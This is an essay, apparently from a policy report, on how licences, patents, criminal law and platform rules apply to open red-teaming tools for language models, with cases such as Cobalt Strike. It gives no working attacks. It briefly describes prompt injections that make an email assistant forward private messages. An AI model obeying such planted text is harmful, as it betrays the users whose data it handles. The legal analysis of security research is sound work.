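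Source-available licences let people read the code but forbid some uses, most often commercial ones. OpenHunterAI, released in September 2026, uses the PolyForm Noncommercial License, which dates from 2019. Developers usually choose such terms for commercial reasons, to stop rivals from selling the free code as a testing service and to charge companies for a separate licence. The terms are a poor security measure because they restrict the wrong users. A consultancy that tests a hospital's chatbot for a fee would need extra permission, but the PolyForm licence expressly allows government institutions to use the code, with no exception for those that employ hackers.

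A fourth family of licences forbids harmful uses. The Hippocratic License bars uses that violate human rights, and Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) list prohibited uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, describe an online generator for RAIL licences that offers 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones, on matters such as deception, malware and breaking the law. A maintainer of a red-team tool could not safely copy such a list, because the tool exists to make models produce harmful output and a clause against generating harmful content would forbid its normal use. The maintainer would have to add an exception for authorised testing, and the scope of that exception would depend on what "authorised" means.

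### Why open source excludes limits on use

A tool with a non-commercial or harmful-use clause is not open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids licences that discriminate against persons or groups (clause 5) or restrict use in a particular field (clause 6). Clause 5 is meant to bring in as many contributors as possible, and clause 6 to prevent "license traps" that exclude businesses. A licence may remind users that export laws apply to them, but it may not make those laws part of its terms.

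Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that developers should not control what people do with a program, just as a pen maker should not control what people write. He also expects restrictions to accumulate. An operating system contains hundreds of components, and if each author banned whatever he disliked, users would have to check every licence before every task. Red-team tools could have the same problem because they borrow from one another, as PyRIT did from garak.

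Stallman's comparison of software to pens is weaker for attack software. People use pens mostly for harmless things, whereas a library of prompt injections is only for attacks, and its uses differ only in whose system is attacked. But he accepts that developers can exercise a different kind of control by deciding which features to write. Developers of a red-team tool can choose which probes to include, and attackers cannot ignore that choice as they can ignore a licence.

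Mitchell (2021), in *Open Source is Discrimination*, disputes that the definition is neutral. He calls the two clauses vague and objects that people use them to attack share-alike licences, which earlier open-source advocates would have defended. This is a fair warning against treating the label as a measure of virtue, but it doesn't help a maintainer who wants both the label and a use restriction, since most companies and funders go by the definition as it stands.

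### A policy beside the licence

Some maintainers keep an open licence and state separately how they want their tool to be used. The tool redteam-ai-benchmark scores language models on questions about offensive security. *Red Team AI Benchmark v1.9.0*, by its pseudonymous maintainer KL3FT3Z, explains why the project file now says that the tool is for authorised red-team labs, commercial security assessments, research and education. The licence is still MIT, and KL3FT3Z concedes that the statement is "not legally enforceable".

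The MIT licence gives everyone permission to use the code without restriction. The owner can ask people elsewhere in the project to behave in a certain way, but those who ignore the request still have permission. By contrast, the PolyForm Project's *PolyForm Noncommercial License 1.0.0* requires users to accept its terms as "strict obligations and conditions" of the permission itself. Someone who breaks those terms is using the code without permission, which gives the owner a copyright claim.

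Two kinds of misuse prompted the new policy. Makers of "uncensored" models had begun to advertise their benchmark scores as proof that the models ignore safety filters, and somebody had built the code into a closed-source attack toolkit. A stricter licence such as the GPL would have helped only with the toolkit, because no copyright licence stops people from quoting a score. Under the GPL, whoever distributed the toolkit would have had to provide its source code, though they could still have used it for attacks.

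KL3FT3Z hopes that the policy will work through reputation, in hiring decisions, conference talks and peer review. That may influence professionals who use their own names, but it won't influence anonymous criminals. The policy also has a small drawback. The project file puts "MIT" and the list of approved uses on the same line, so a cautious company lawyer may wonder whether the list is binding. A maintainer who wants such a policy should keep it in its own file and say plainly that it doesn't change the licence.

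### Who would notice a breach, and who could sue

In every licence family, the copyright owner is the one who can sue over a breach. A project with many contributors may have several owners, each holding the copyright to a part. The families differ more in whether the owner would learn of a breach.

| Condition | Example of a breach | Who might notice | Can the owner identify the offender? |
|---|---|---|---|
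| Keep the notice (MIT, Apache 2.0) | A company ships the code in a product without the notice | Anyone who inspects the product | Usually, since the product has a seller |
| Share the source (GPL, AGPL) | A company sells a modified scanner and withholds its source | Customers and competitors | Usually |
| No commercial use (PolyForm) | A consultancy runs the tool for a paying client | Staff or the client | If somebody reports it |
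| No harmful use (RAIL, Hippocratic) | A fraudster uses a probe to get scam emails written | Perhaps the company that runs the model | Rarely |

McDuff and colleagues support use restrictions but call the means of detecting breaches "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect certain code in a project, but not what somebody does with it. Large companies may be able to trace how people use their work, but small research groups usually can't.

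Restrictions can still deter companies, which are identifiable, have assets to lose and employ lawyers who read licences. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) expects private companies to comply with use policies on downloadable models because of the legal risk, even though it doubts that courts would enforce those policies. This is plausible, but the evidence suggests that developers are careless about licence terms.

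Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from AI models to the projects that use them. They took 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python files that mention them, and confirmed from the code that 136,375 projects ran one. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's permissive licence dropped restrictions that came with the model. Licences with limits on use survived least often, in 0.4% of cases, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial licences. An automated tool they built could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts.

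These figures measure only whether licence terms are passed on. A developer who drops a clause against surveillance has not necessarily spied on anyone, and a program that only downloads a model may not need the same licence as the model. But the program's next user will probably never see the clause, so it cannot deter them. Even the light conditions of permissive licences are often not met. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 462 AI models and datasets that major organisations had labelled as permissively licensed, only 7 came with both the licence text and a copyright notice.

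Model owners also seem reluctant to enforce use restrictions in court. In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or an injunction over its use terms, although some had suspended accounts. People were openly using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence appeared to forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over such images, but the model's developers did not. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses to ban, partly because private terms also deter honest researchers.

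### Cobalt Strike, where copyright reached criminals

Copyright can be useful against criminals, as the case of Cobalt Strike shows. Cobalt Strike is a proprietary tool that penetration testers use to imitate an intruder already inside a network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals stole older versions, removed the copy protection, and used them in ransomware attacks, including one on Ireland's health service. Microsoft reported that attackers had used these cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

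Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association that shares security information among health organisations, sued 16 unidentified defendants in a federal court in New York. The complaint linked the defendants to ransomware groups such as Conti and LockBit, according to SecurityWeek. On 31 March 2023 the court issued an order that let the companies seize domain names, have servers in the United States taken offline, and do the same to new servers as they appeared, according to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023). They also got a temporary restraining order against people infringing their copyright. For servers in Latin America and the European Union, they notified the hosting companies.

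The plaintiffs had to find the servers, show that the software on them was an illegal copy, and get the hosting companies to act, but they didn't need to know who the criminals were. In *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), Microsoft said that the attackers' exact identities were unknown and that it expected them to try again.

Two years later, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed had fallen by 80%. The partners had seized more than 200 domains, and servers now stayed up after detection for less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In July 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency had flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them.

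Fortra gives no counts behind the 80%, which according to ITPro refers to copies observed on a daily basis. That number can fall even if criminals set up as many copies as before. Suppose they set up 100 copies a week and each one runs for five weeks, so about 500 are online on any given day. If takedowns cut that to one week, only about 100 are online, a fall of 80%. This would still be useful, because each copy would have less time to do damage.

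Criminals can also switch to other tools. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes a break-in lasting nearly two months in which the attackers used Cobalt Strike alongside a similar product, Brute Ratel, and several other malicious programs. Losing one of these tools might have slowed the attackers without stopping them. Police action and changes to Cobalt Strike itself also came in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to copyright.

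Still, the lawsuit relied on the right to stop unauthorised copying, which the maintainer of a permissively licensed tool gives away. A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike is illegal whatever its user does with it, but PyRIT's MIT licence lets anyone copy the tool, including criminals. Microsoft could not ask a host to remove a criminal's copy for copyright infringement, even if the criminal was using it to commit fraud. A harmful-use clause would preserve a claim in principle, but the owner would have to prove what the person was doing with the tool.

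A restrictive licence would therefore be more effective for an AI-driven penetration-testing tool than for a model-testing one. Unauthorised Cobalt Strike servers are visible from the internet, as many ARTEX control panels were, but someone who runs garak's probes from a laptop has no server for an investigator to find. To enforce the licence, the tool's owner also needs money and persistence, which Fortra and Microsoft had but a hobbyist usually lacks.

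### How the licence affects adoption

Most research on use-restricted licences concerns models and counts how many developers choose such licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) examined 174,163 models with licences on Hugging Face. RAIL licences rose from 1% of the total in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Much of the growth came from image generators after Stable Diffusion adopted a RAIL licence. Anyone who shares a modified version of Stable Diffusion has to pass on its restrictions, so some developers probably used RAIL because they had to. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

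RAIL's share has since fallen. In their 2025 study of 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence, McDuff and colleagues put RAIL at 12.1% and open-source licences at 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than 650,000. The number of RAIL models therefore nearly doubled, from 41,700 in January 2024 to about 79,000, while their share halved. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true only of the number. Jewitt and colleagues sorted the licences differently and found that 19% of licensed models had AI-specific terms in April 2025, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

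People who write code have shown much less interest in AI-specific licences. In the GitHub projects that Jewitt and colleagues studied, 90.6% of the licences were permissive, 6.3% were GPL-type share-alike licences, and 0.2% were AI-specific.

None of this proves that restrictions drive users away. The most popular models may be popular because of their quality, and developers who worry about misuse may choose stricter terms for models that would have had fewer users anyway. GitHub star counts don't prove it either. Agent Security Index lists 26,998 stars for Promptfoo, which uses the MIT licence, and 1,294 for promptmap, which uses the GPL. But promptmap does a narrower job, and AgentDojo, which also uses the MIT licence, has fewer stars than either.

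Projects that change their licence would make a better test, because the product stays roughly the same. A restriction can also affect work built on the product. The research institute Ai2 first released Dolma, a collection of training text, with limits on its use. It then moved Dolma to an open data licence, which McDuff and colleagues say enabled it to release models trained on the collection under Apache 2.0. A restricted attack library could similarly stop other maintainers from including its probes in their open-source tools.

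A maintainer who wants both wide use and some control can license the parts separately, with the test code under MIT or Apache 2.0 and the sensitive attacks under a signed agreement. If an attack leaks, she has a list of the people who received it, and can sue any of them who broke the agreement, even if copyright doesn't protect the text. The agreement does not bind a stranger who finds the leaked attack online.

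## Patent terms and their effect on adoption

Permission to copy a red-team tool's code doesn't include permission to use a patented method. Under American law, a patent's owner controls who may make, use, sell or import the invention, so merely running a program can infringe a patent.

Suppose a security firm patents a method of choosing each new attack prompt based on the target's last refusal, and publishes a tool that uses it. A programmer who develops the same method without seeing the tool has copied nothing, so the firm has no copyright claim against her. It could still sue her for patent infringement, because independent invention is no defence. Someone who downloads the tool clearly has permission to copy the code under its licence, but also needs permission to use the patented method.

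Some licences include a patent grant, a clause in which contributors permit the use of their patents that cover the code. According to Google's *Patents in Open Source*, about half of all open-source licences contain one. Among the main model-testing tools, only garak and AI-Infra-Guard have one, because they use Apache 2.0. The others use MIT, which doesn't mention patents.

### How the licences differ

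Lawyers disagree about whether the MIT licence's general permission covers patents. The licence lets people "deal in the Software without restriction", including using and selling copies. PLI, an American organisation that trains lawyers, points out that "use", "sell" and "deal in" are patent terms. *Why so little love for the patent grant in the MIT License?* treats the sentence as an express licence that isn't limited to any one kind of right. It notes that the sentence mentions neither patents nor copyright, yet nobody worries that the copyright licence is merely implied.

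A 1927 US Supreme Court case supports this reading. During the First World War, the telephone company AT&T told the government that it would not interfere with the production of patented vacuum tubes, and gave the manufacturers drawings. The court held that this conduct amounted to a licence, although AT&T had never formally granted one. AT&T had also reserved its right to claim payment, so an implied licence is not necessarily free. The MIT text helps users here because it grants permission "free of charge".

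Cowan (2007), in *For Approval*, reported that MIT, the university that gave the licence its name, denied making blanket patent grants by implication, which left it free to sell exclusive patent licences. Rosen (2016), in *Views on React licensing?*, thought that people who lawfully acquire software get an implied right to use it, but that this right may not extend to modified versions. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Patents and Open Source*, no court has settled whether the MIT licence implies a patent licence, and the answer may depend on the facts and the country.

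Section 3 of Apache 2.0 is much clearer. Each contributor grants a free, worldwide licence only to those of its patents that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or combined with the work it was added to. If the security firm contributes its prompt-choosing module to a scanner, everyone may use the module's patented method in the scanner, but they get no rights to the firm's separate patent on attacking image models, even if somebody else later adds code that uses it.

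The same section contains a patent retaliation clause. Anyone who sues claiming that the tool infringes a patent loses their patent license for it on the day they file.

Section 11 of GPLv3 covers more patents. A contributor licenses every patent it holds that its published version would infringe, even if the infringing code came from others, and the grant expressly extends to patents it acquires later. The grant excludes patents that only somebody else's later changes would infringe. If a company distributes the tool and grants a patent licence to some recipients, Section 11 automatically extends that licence to all the others. The seller of a GPLv3 scanner therefore couldn't promise not to sue its paying customers over its patents without giving free users the same protection.

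Section 10 of GPLv3 contains its retaliation rule, which forbids users to sue over patents in the program. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the licence, used this rule to make GPLv3 compatible with Apache's clause, but the penalty may be harsher than Apache's. According to draft teaching material from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, a user who sues may lose permission to use the work, whereas Apache 2.0 takes away only the patent permission.

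People who publish attack libraries or test data often consider Creative Commons Zero, which gives up the owner's copyright but expressly keeps their patent rights. The Open Source Initiative raised concerns about this patent clause in 2012. Creative Commons Zero would be a poor choice for a firm that wants to reassure users about its patents.

### A bank, a contributor and an outsider

Suppose a bank runs the scanner with the security firm's module. A few years later, the firm sues the bank to collect royalties on its patent.

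If the scanner is under the MIT licence, the bank can argue that the firm permitted the use by publishing the module under that licence. This is a good argument, but the bank may have to pay lawyers to make it. Its position is weaker if it has modified the module, because of the doubt that Rosen raises. If the scanner is under Apache 2.0, the bank can rely on the patent grant in section 3, and the firm will probably not sue.

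Suppose the bank has its own patent on a way of scoring chat transcripts and believes the scanner's judge infringes it. If the scanner is Apache-licensed and the bank sues its maintainer over the judge, the bank loses its patent permission from every contributor, including the security firm. The bank may still copy the code, but the firm can sue if the bank keeps running the module. The bank would lose the same permission by suing a rival bank for using the judge, or by making the claim as a counterclaim in a suit somebody else started. It could sue the firm over an unrelated patent on card payments without losing anything. The MIT license has no retaliation clause, so under it the bank could sue over the judge and keep whatever implied permission it has.

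Neither licence protects the bank if a university that never contributed to the scanner holds a patent on the same method, because contributors can only license patents they control. The bank could buy a licence from the university, stop using the method or try to show that the patent is invalid.

Some companies reduce this risk by joining a defensive network such as the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to assert their patents against a defined list of open-source technologies. The agreement would protect the bank only if the university were a member and the list covered the scanner.

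Patent coverage also depends on where a tool's code came from. Mozilla's Apache 2.0 scanner is built on garak, so its users benefit from the patent grants of garak's contributors. PyRIT uses the MIT license but includes attack techniques taken from garak. If its developers copied Apache-licensed code, the Apache terms still apply to that code. If they rewrote a technique from scratch, garak's patent grants may not cover the new version, though this would matter only if a garak contributor had a patent on the technique.

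### Patents on automated red teaming

At least one applicant wants a patent on automated red teaming itself. Piper Rudnick's *Systems and Methods for the Red Team of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a pending Argentine application, listed under the name of a law firm that became part of DLA Piper. The proposed system pairs topics with kinds of interaction in a table, writes attack prompts for the combinations, and sends them to a language model. For a bank's chatbot, the table might pair two topics, loans and account privacy, with two kinds of interaction, an angry customer and a person posing as an employee, giving four combinations to test.

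This description is broad enough to worry other tool makers, but an examiner may narrow or reject the application. An Argentine patent would apply only in Argentina. The application claims priority from February 2024, a year before the Argentine filing, which suggests the applicant had already filed in another country.

A single application doesn't show how many such patents exist. Patent offices usually keep new applications secret for about 18 months, and a patent that covers red teaming might not use that term. A company that depends on a tool would need a professional search in each country where it operates to find out who might sue.

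Published tools can help defeat weak patents, because an invention has to be new to be patented. Software and papers published before 7 February 2024 could count against the Piper Rudnick application. The Open Source Initiative recommends that projects record when their code first became public, partly for this purpose. A method that a company uses only internally normally can't block someone else's later patent this way, which is a small disadvantage of keeping a tool secret.

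The Open Source Initiative considers patent claims by outsiders against open-source projects relatively rare. Companies that take part in open source would damage their standing by making such claims. Free software also looks like a poor source of royalties, although a bank that uses it may look like a better one.

### Evidence on adoption

The best-known dispute over a patent clause concerned React, Facebook's software for building web interfaces. Facebook published it under BSD, a permissive licence similar to MIT, and added a separate patent grant. *React's license* (2016) explains that users might want such a grant because courts differ on whether a software licence implies a patent licence. Google and Oracle had also written express grants. But Facebook's retaliation clause was much broader than the Apache licence's. A user who sued Facebook over any patent, even one unrelated to React,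 could lose the grant.

In July 2017 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under these terms. In September Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, announced it would move away from React. About a week later, Facebook said it would relicense React under the MIT license. The change removed the retaliation clause, but React's users also lost the express patent grant.

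The React dispute shows that a broad retaliation clause can deter important users. But most developers probably didn't mind the clause much, since React became very popular while it was in force. The dispute also isn't evidence against retaliation clauses in general, because the Apache Software Foundation's own licence has one.

In January 2005 IBM promised not to assert 500 software patents against anyone working on open-source software, and other companies added 29. In *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016) followed 2,054 American software start-ups from 1999 to 2009 to study how these pledges related to new open-source products. They used press releases to find each start-up's first open-source product in each of 33 software markets, and counted 242 such entries by 85 firms. They compared changes in the number of entries with the number of pledged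 patent claims relevant to each market.

A 10% increase in pledged claims was associated with 1% to 3% more entries by start-ups. The increase was about 4% to 5.5% in markets where new inventions built heavily on older ones. The start-ups made only about 22 entries a year across all 33 markets, so 1% to 3% more would mean one extra entry every 1.5 to 4.5 years. The pledge as a whole may have had a larger effect, since it started from nothing and so was much more than a 10% increase.

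Wen and her co-authors could not separate the pledge's effect from that of IBM's other support for open source. IBM had already promised in 2004 not to assert its patents against the core of Linux, and had helped to set up a legal defence fund. Entry into the relevant markets also started to rise in 2003 and 2004, before the pledge. They attribute this to IBM's earlier actions, which is plausible because they found no such rise in 2002. They also found no clear effect on closed-source products, which is consistent with the pledge being the cause, but 45% of the product announcements used for this check lacked a market code.

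Lawsuits provide evidence of the opposite effect. *The Impact of Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement on Open Source Software Project Success* (Wen, Forman and Graham, 2013) examines projects hosted on SourceForge around the time of two lawsuits. The first was a copyright case from March 2003, in which the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had wrongly copied Unix code into Linux. In the second, FireStar and DataTern sued Red Hat in June 2006 over a patent on connecting certain programs to databases.

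The researchers compared projects related to each lawsuit with other projects, before and after the suit. After SCO sued, downloads of projects with similar technology fell 15% more than downloads of the other projects, and their developers completed 45% less work. For business software that ran only on Linux, the figures were 34% and 86%.

The Red Hat case is more relevant to patents. *The Implications of Incumbent Intellectual Property Strategies for Open Source Software Success* (Wen, 2012), the dissertation behind the published study, reports that downloads fell 13% more for projects with similar technology than for the control group, and 16% to 17% more for projects built on JBoss, the Red Hat platform at issue.

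Some of these results rest on very few projects. The summary statistics in Wen's dissertation imply that its version of the 86% figure was based on only two business projects. The download figures in the Red Hat case are more reliable, since they cover roughly 40 projects in the first group and 30 in the second. But when Wen compared the JBoss projects only with similar Java projects, the difference shrank to 11% or 12% and was only weakly significant. Both comparisons also stop five months after the suit, so they can't show whether users came back later.

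Most of the projects that lost downloads had not faced a lawsuit. If a patent holder sued the maintainer of one red-team scanner, companies might therefore avoid similar scanners too, at least for a while.

None of this research compares tools that differ only in their patent terms, so we can't use it to estimate how many users Microsoft's PyRIT would gain by moving from MIT to Apache 2.0. Promptfoo's large following under MIT suggests that most users don't insist on a patent grant. Cautious companies might insist on one, and a contributor that doesn't plan to collect royalties gives up little by granting it. Apache 2.0 therefore seems the better choice for a new tool with several corporate contributors.

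### Could a patent restrain misuse?

A patent could restrain misuse better than a copyright licence in one respect. The patent owner can refuse permission for particular uses, and a user can't escape that restriction by rewriting the code.

The best precedent comes from biology. The Broad Institute, an American research centre, holds important patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR, and its licences forbid some uses on ethical grounds. When it licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it ruled out sterile seeds, which farmers have to buy again every year; gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population; and work on commercial tobacco products. Its licensing policy also excludes editing human embryos.

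These terms can work on a company like Monsanto because it needs the licence. It spends years developing a crop, has to get regulators' approval and sells the seeds under its own name. The Broad Institute would probably hear about a product that the licence forbids, and could sue or withdraw the licence.

Patent terms are much less effective at restraining someone who never asks for permission. For example, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. A Chinese court later jailed him for practising medicine illegally, not for infringing a patent.

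A fraudster needs no laboratory or official approval to use a downloaded red-team tool, and a patent owner would find him as hard to identify as a copyright owner would. If the police caught him, the threat of patent damages would add little to the threat of prison. He would use the patented method without a licence, but a bank or university would have to negotiate for one or avoid the method.

A patent also can't keep an attack method secret. The applicant has to explain the method well enough for a skilled reader to carry it out, and the patent office normally publishes the explanation. Patenting a dangerous new attack would therefore help criminals more than keeping it internal.

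A patent owner can't easily combine ethical terms with an open-source release. If a security firm contributes its patented method to a tool under Apache 2.0, section 3 of the license grants everyone the right to use the method in that tool for any purpose. To keep control, the firm would have to leave the method out of the open version.

A patent might be useful against a company that openly sells attacks to anyone who pays, since it has an address and customers. The patent owner would not have to prove what the customers did with the attacks, but she would have to show that the service used her method, which may be impossible to see from outside. She also could not use the quick copyright complaints that helped Fortra against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, because hosting companies usually have no routine procedure for patent claims.

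## Laws and platform rules for makers, hosts and users

Criminal law can cover people whom a licence or patent can't, because a prosecutor doesn't need to own any rights in the red-team tool. It can also apply to honest testers. The rules vary by country and differ for the person who makes the tool, the platform that hosts it and the person who runs it.

### The maker: purpose, intent and belief

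Many national laws against hacking tools follow Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty (reprinted in Council of Europe, 2025). Countries that join agree to punish people who make, sell, distribute or possess a program designed or adapted primarily for a computer offence, such as breaking into a system or damaging data. This applies only if the person intends somebody to use the program for such an offence. The article also confirms that people who make or hold a program for authorised testing are not liable.

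The word "primarily" in the Convention on Cybercrime was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters thought a rule limited to programs made only for crime would be too hard to enforce, and a rule covering every program that criminals could use would be too broad. They expected their wording to exclude most dual-use tools. But the report isn't binding, and each country has written its own version of the offence.

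Germany's version, section 202c of the Criminal Code, sets a maximum sentence of two years for preparing a computer offence by making or distributing a program whose "purpose" is to commit one. Schuster (2008) found contradictory explanations of "purpose" in the legislative record and warned that the section would cover dual-use tools if the word meant what a program can objectively do.

In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's constitutional court (BVerfG) held that a program falls under § 202c of the Criminal Code (StGB) only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing the offences named there. That intention must be visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at criminals. It isn't enough that the program could be used for a crime. The court also thought that a tester who obtains real malware for an authorised security check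 lacks the necessary intent. But it did not accept the complaints for a full decision. The lawyer Kerner, in *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB // Reality Check*, describes the ruling as an indication of how to read § 202c in line with the constitution. Other courts will probably follow it, though it doesn't formally bind them.

German researchers still worry about section 202c. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the country's association of computer scientists, argues in its lobbying entry *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026) that the section makes it hard for researchers to show that their work is legitimate. Prosecutors have to prove criminal purpose in court, but the police may seize a researcher's computers long before that. Section 202a, on access to protected data, is the greater risk for people who test other people's systems. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer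 €3,000 under that section after he found a password in a company's software and used it to open an exposed database.

That year, the German justice ministry proposed a remedy in a draft bill, BMJ (2024). Researchers would commit no offence by accessing a system if they needed the access to find a flaw and meant to report it. The bill would also raise penalties for attacks on critical infrastructure. According to heise online's *The new cybercriminal law*, the ministry deliberately left section 202c unchanged, because preparing for lawful access would then be lawful too. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass the bill. The next coalition promised researchers legal certainty, but in August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026) wrote that the law still criminalised outsiders who look for flaws.

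Section 3A, one of the *Computer misuse offences* in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, is broader than the German section. It applies to any "article", which includes any program or data, as it does in the older version in UNODC's *3A Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*. The article doesn't need a criminal purpose. A person commits the offence by making or supplying it intending that somebody use it for a computer offence, or by supplying it believing that such use is "likely".

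| Law | What the tool must be | What the maker must intend or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | A program designed or adapted primarily for computer offences | Intends somebody to use it for one |
| Germany, section 202c | A program whose purpose is a computer offence | Knowingly prepares such an offence, her own or somebody else's |
| UK, section 3A | Any program or data | Intends criminal use or, if she supplies it, believes criminal use is likely |

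The belief test is hard to apply to a tool released to the public. Suppose a maintainer expects 420 people to use her scanner and 20 of them to attack others with it. She believes that somebody will almost certainly commit an offence with the tool, but that any given copy has only about a 5% chance of being misused. The section doesn't make clear which of these beliefs counts. In *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to look at the tool's general use, including whether its makers developed it solely for crime and whether many people use it legitimately. By that standard, the maintainers of garak and PyRIT face little risk of prosecution. Someone who kept distributing ARTEX after the FBI's November alert would find it harder to deny believing that criminals were likely to use it.

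All three laws also require a second offence that somebody could use the tool to commit. A program that breaks into servers clearly meets this requirement, but a jailbreak may not. Someone who uses her own account to get a chatbot to write something rude hasn't obviously gained access to protected data or damaged anything. A prompt injection that makes a stranger's email assistant forward private messages is much closer to ordinary hacking. Courts have had little chance to decide where the line is. Until they do, a maintainer takes a greater legal risk by publishing working injections against other people's agents than by publishing jailbreaks.

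### Export controls and European product law

A maker who publishes code online also sends it abroad. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some 40 countries, has covered products specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which evades a computer's protection to take data or run an outsider's instructions. A scanner that sends text to a chatbot fits this description poorly, but an AI-driven penetration-testing tool fits it better if it plants programs on other people's machines and directs them.

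Published code is largely exempt from export controls. The agreement excludes software in the public domain, meaning software available without restrictions on passing it on, even if it is copyrighted. American rules similarly exempt published software. Gated access can therefore create an export problem that open publication avoids. A German maintainer who puts her attack library on a public page can normally rely on the exclusion, but if she sends the same files privately to a vetted tester in Singapore, she has to check whether they are controlled. Later amendments also exempt some exchanges of technical information for disclosing flaws or responding to attacks, so coordinated disclosure across borders is usually possible.

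The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act deals with the security of the tool itself. It applies mainly to manufacturers, who must repair vulnerabilities in the products they sell and, since 11 September 2026, report those that attackers are exploiting. Most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A company that sells a product containing a scanner has all these duties, even if the scanner was published by a hobbyist who has none because they earn no money from it.

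Between the two, the act has a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. This is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaching the act. These duties concern flaws in the scanner's own code, such as one that lets a hostile model take over the tester's computer, so a steward doesn't have to report when the scanner's probes succeed against somebody's chatbot.

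### The host: what GitHub and Hugging Face allow

In March 2021, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed proof-of-concept code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's mail server, Exchange. Criminals were attacking those flaws at the time. According to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*, many people alleged that GitHub had acted at Microsoft's request, while GitHub said that exploit code for flaws under active attack broke its rules.

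GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permitted dual-use security research after a month of public comment, and the current rules still do. GitHub forbids people to use the platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example to deliver malware or control hijacked computers. It defines technical harms as things like downtime, physical damage and data loss. Using a jailbreak to write a fraudulent letter causes none of these, so a jailbreak library seems to fall outside this particular ban even if criminals use it. GitHub also asks owners of potentially harmful research code to describe the danger and give a contact for complaints.

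GitHub can still step in if attackers actively and widely abuse a dual-use project. According to The Hacker News (2021), it may then require a login to view the content or, as a last resort, remove it. A login requirement does little against criminals, who can open an account, and both measures may come too late. ARTEX was public for more than ten weeks before its author, not GitHub, withdrew it.

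Hugging Face lets people who upload a model or dataset require users to identify themselves and accept conditions before getting access. This suits an attack model or a sensitive attack library better than a public GitHub repository, which anyone can open. Hugging Face's staff can also block access themselves, as they did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for racist abuse. The case shows that the platform will block a whole model over what it may produce, although GPT-4chan wasn't an attack tool.

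The law gives hosts considerable room to make these choices. In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects them from civil claims over what users post, but not from federal criminal charges. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it finds out. A vague complaint that a scanner is dangerous usually wouldn't prove it illegal.

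### The user: computer crime, copyright and terms of use

The main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a policeman who looked up a number plate for money, in a database he was entitled to use, had not exceeded his access. A person does so only by entering parts of a system that are closed to them. Similarly, a tester who sends forbidden prompts through an ordinary account probably isn't committing this offence, though the court left open whether a contract alone can close off part of a system. The ruling is unlikely to help a tester whose prompt injection retrieves another customer's files.

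Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still use their own laws, and a company with at least $5,000 in losses may be able to sue under the federal act. The policy also refers to security flaws, and it is unclear whether these include a model's racial bias or answers that explain chemical weapons.

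Section 1201 of American copyright law forbids people to circumvent technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the office refused in October 2024. It wasn't persuaded that section 1201 was the obstacle, since the researchers mostly feared account bans and breaches of providers' terms, which an exemption could not prevent. The decision is somewhat reassuring for people who write jailbreaks, because it suggests that ordinary prompting doesn't circumvent a lock, but it didn't declare such research lawful in general.

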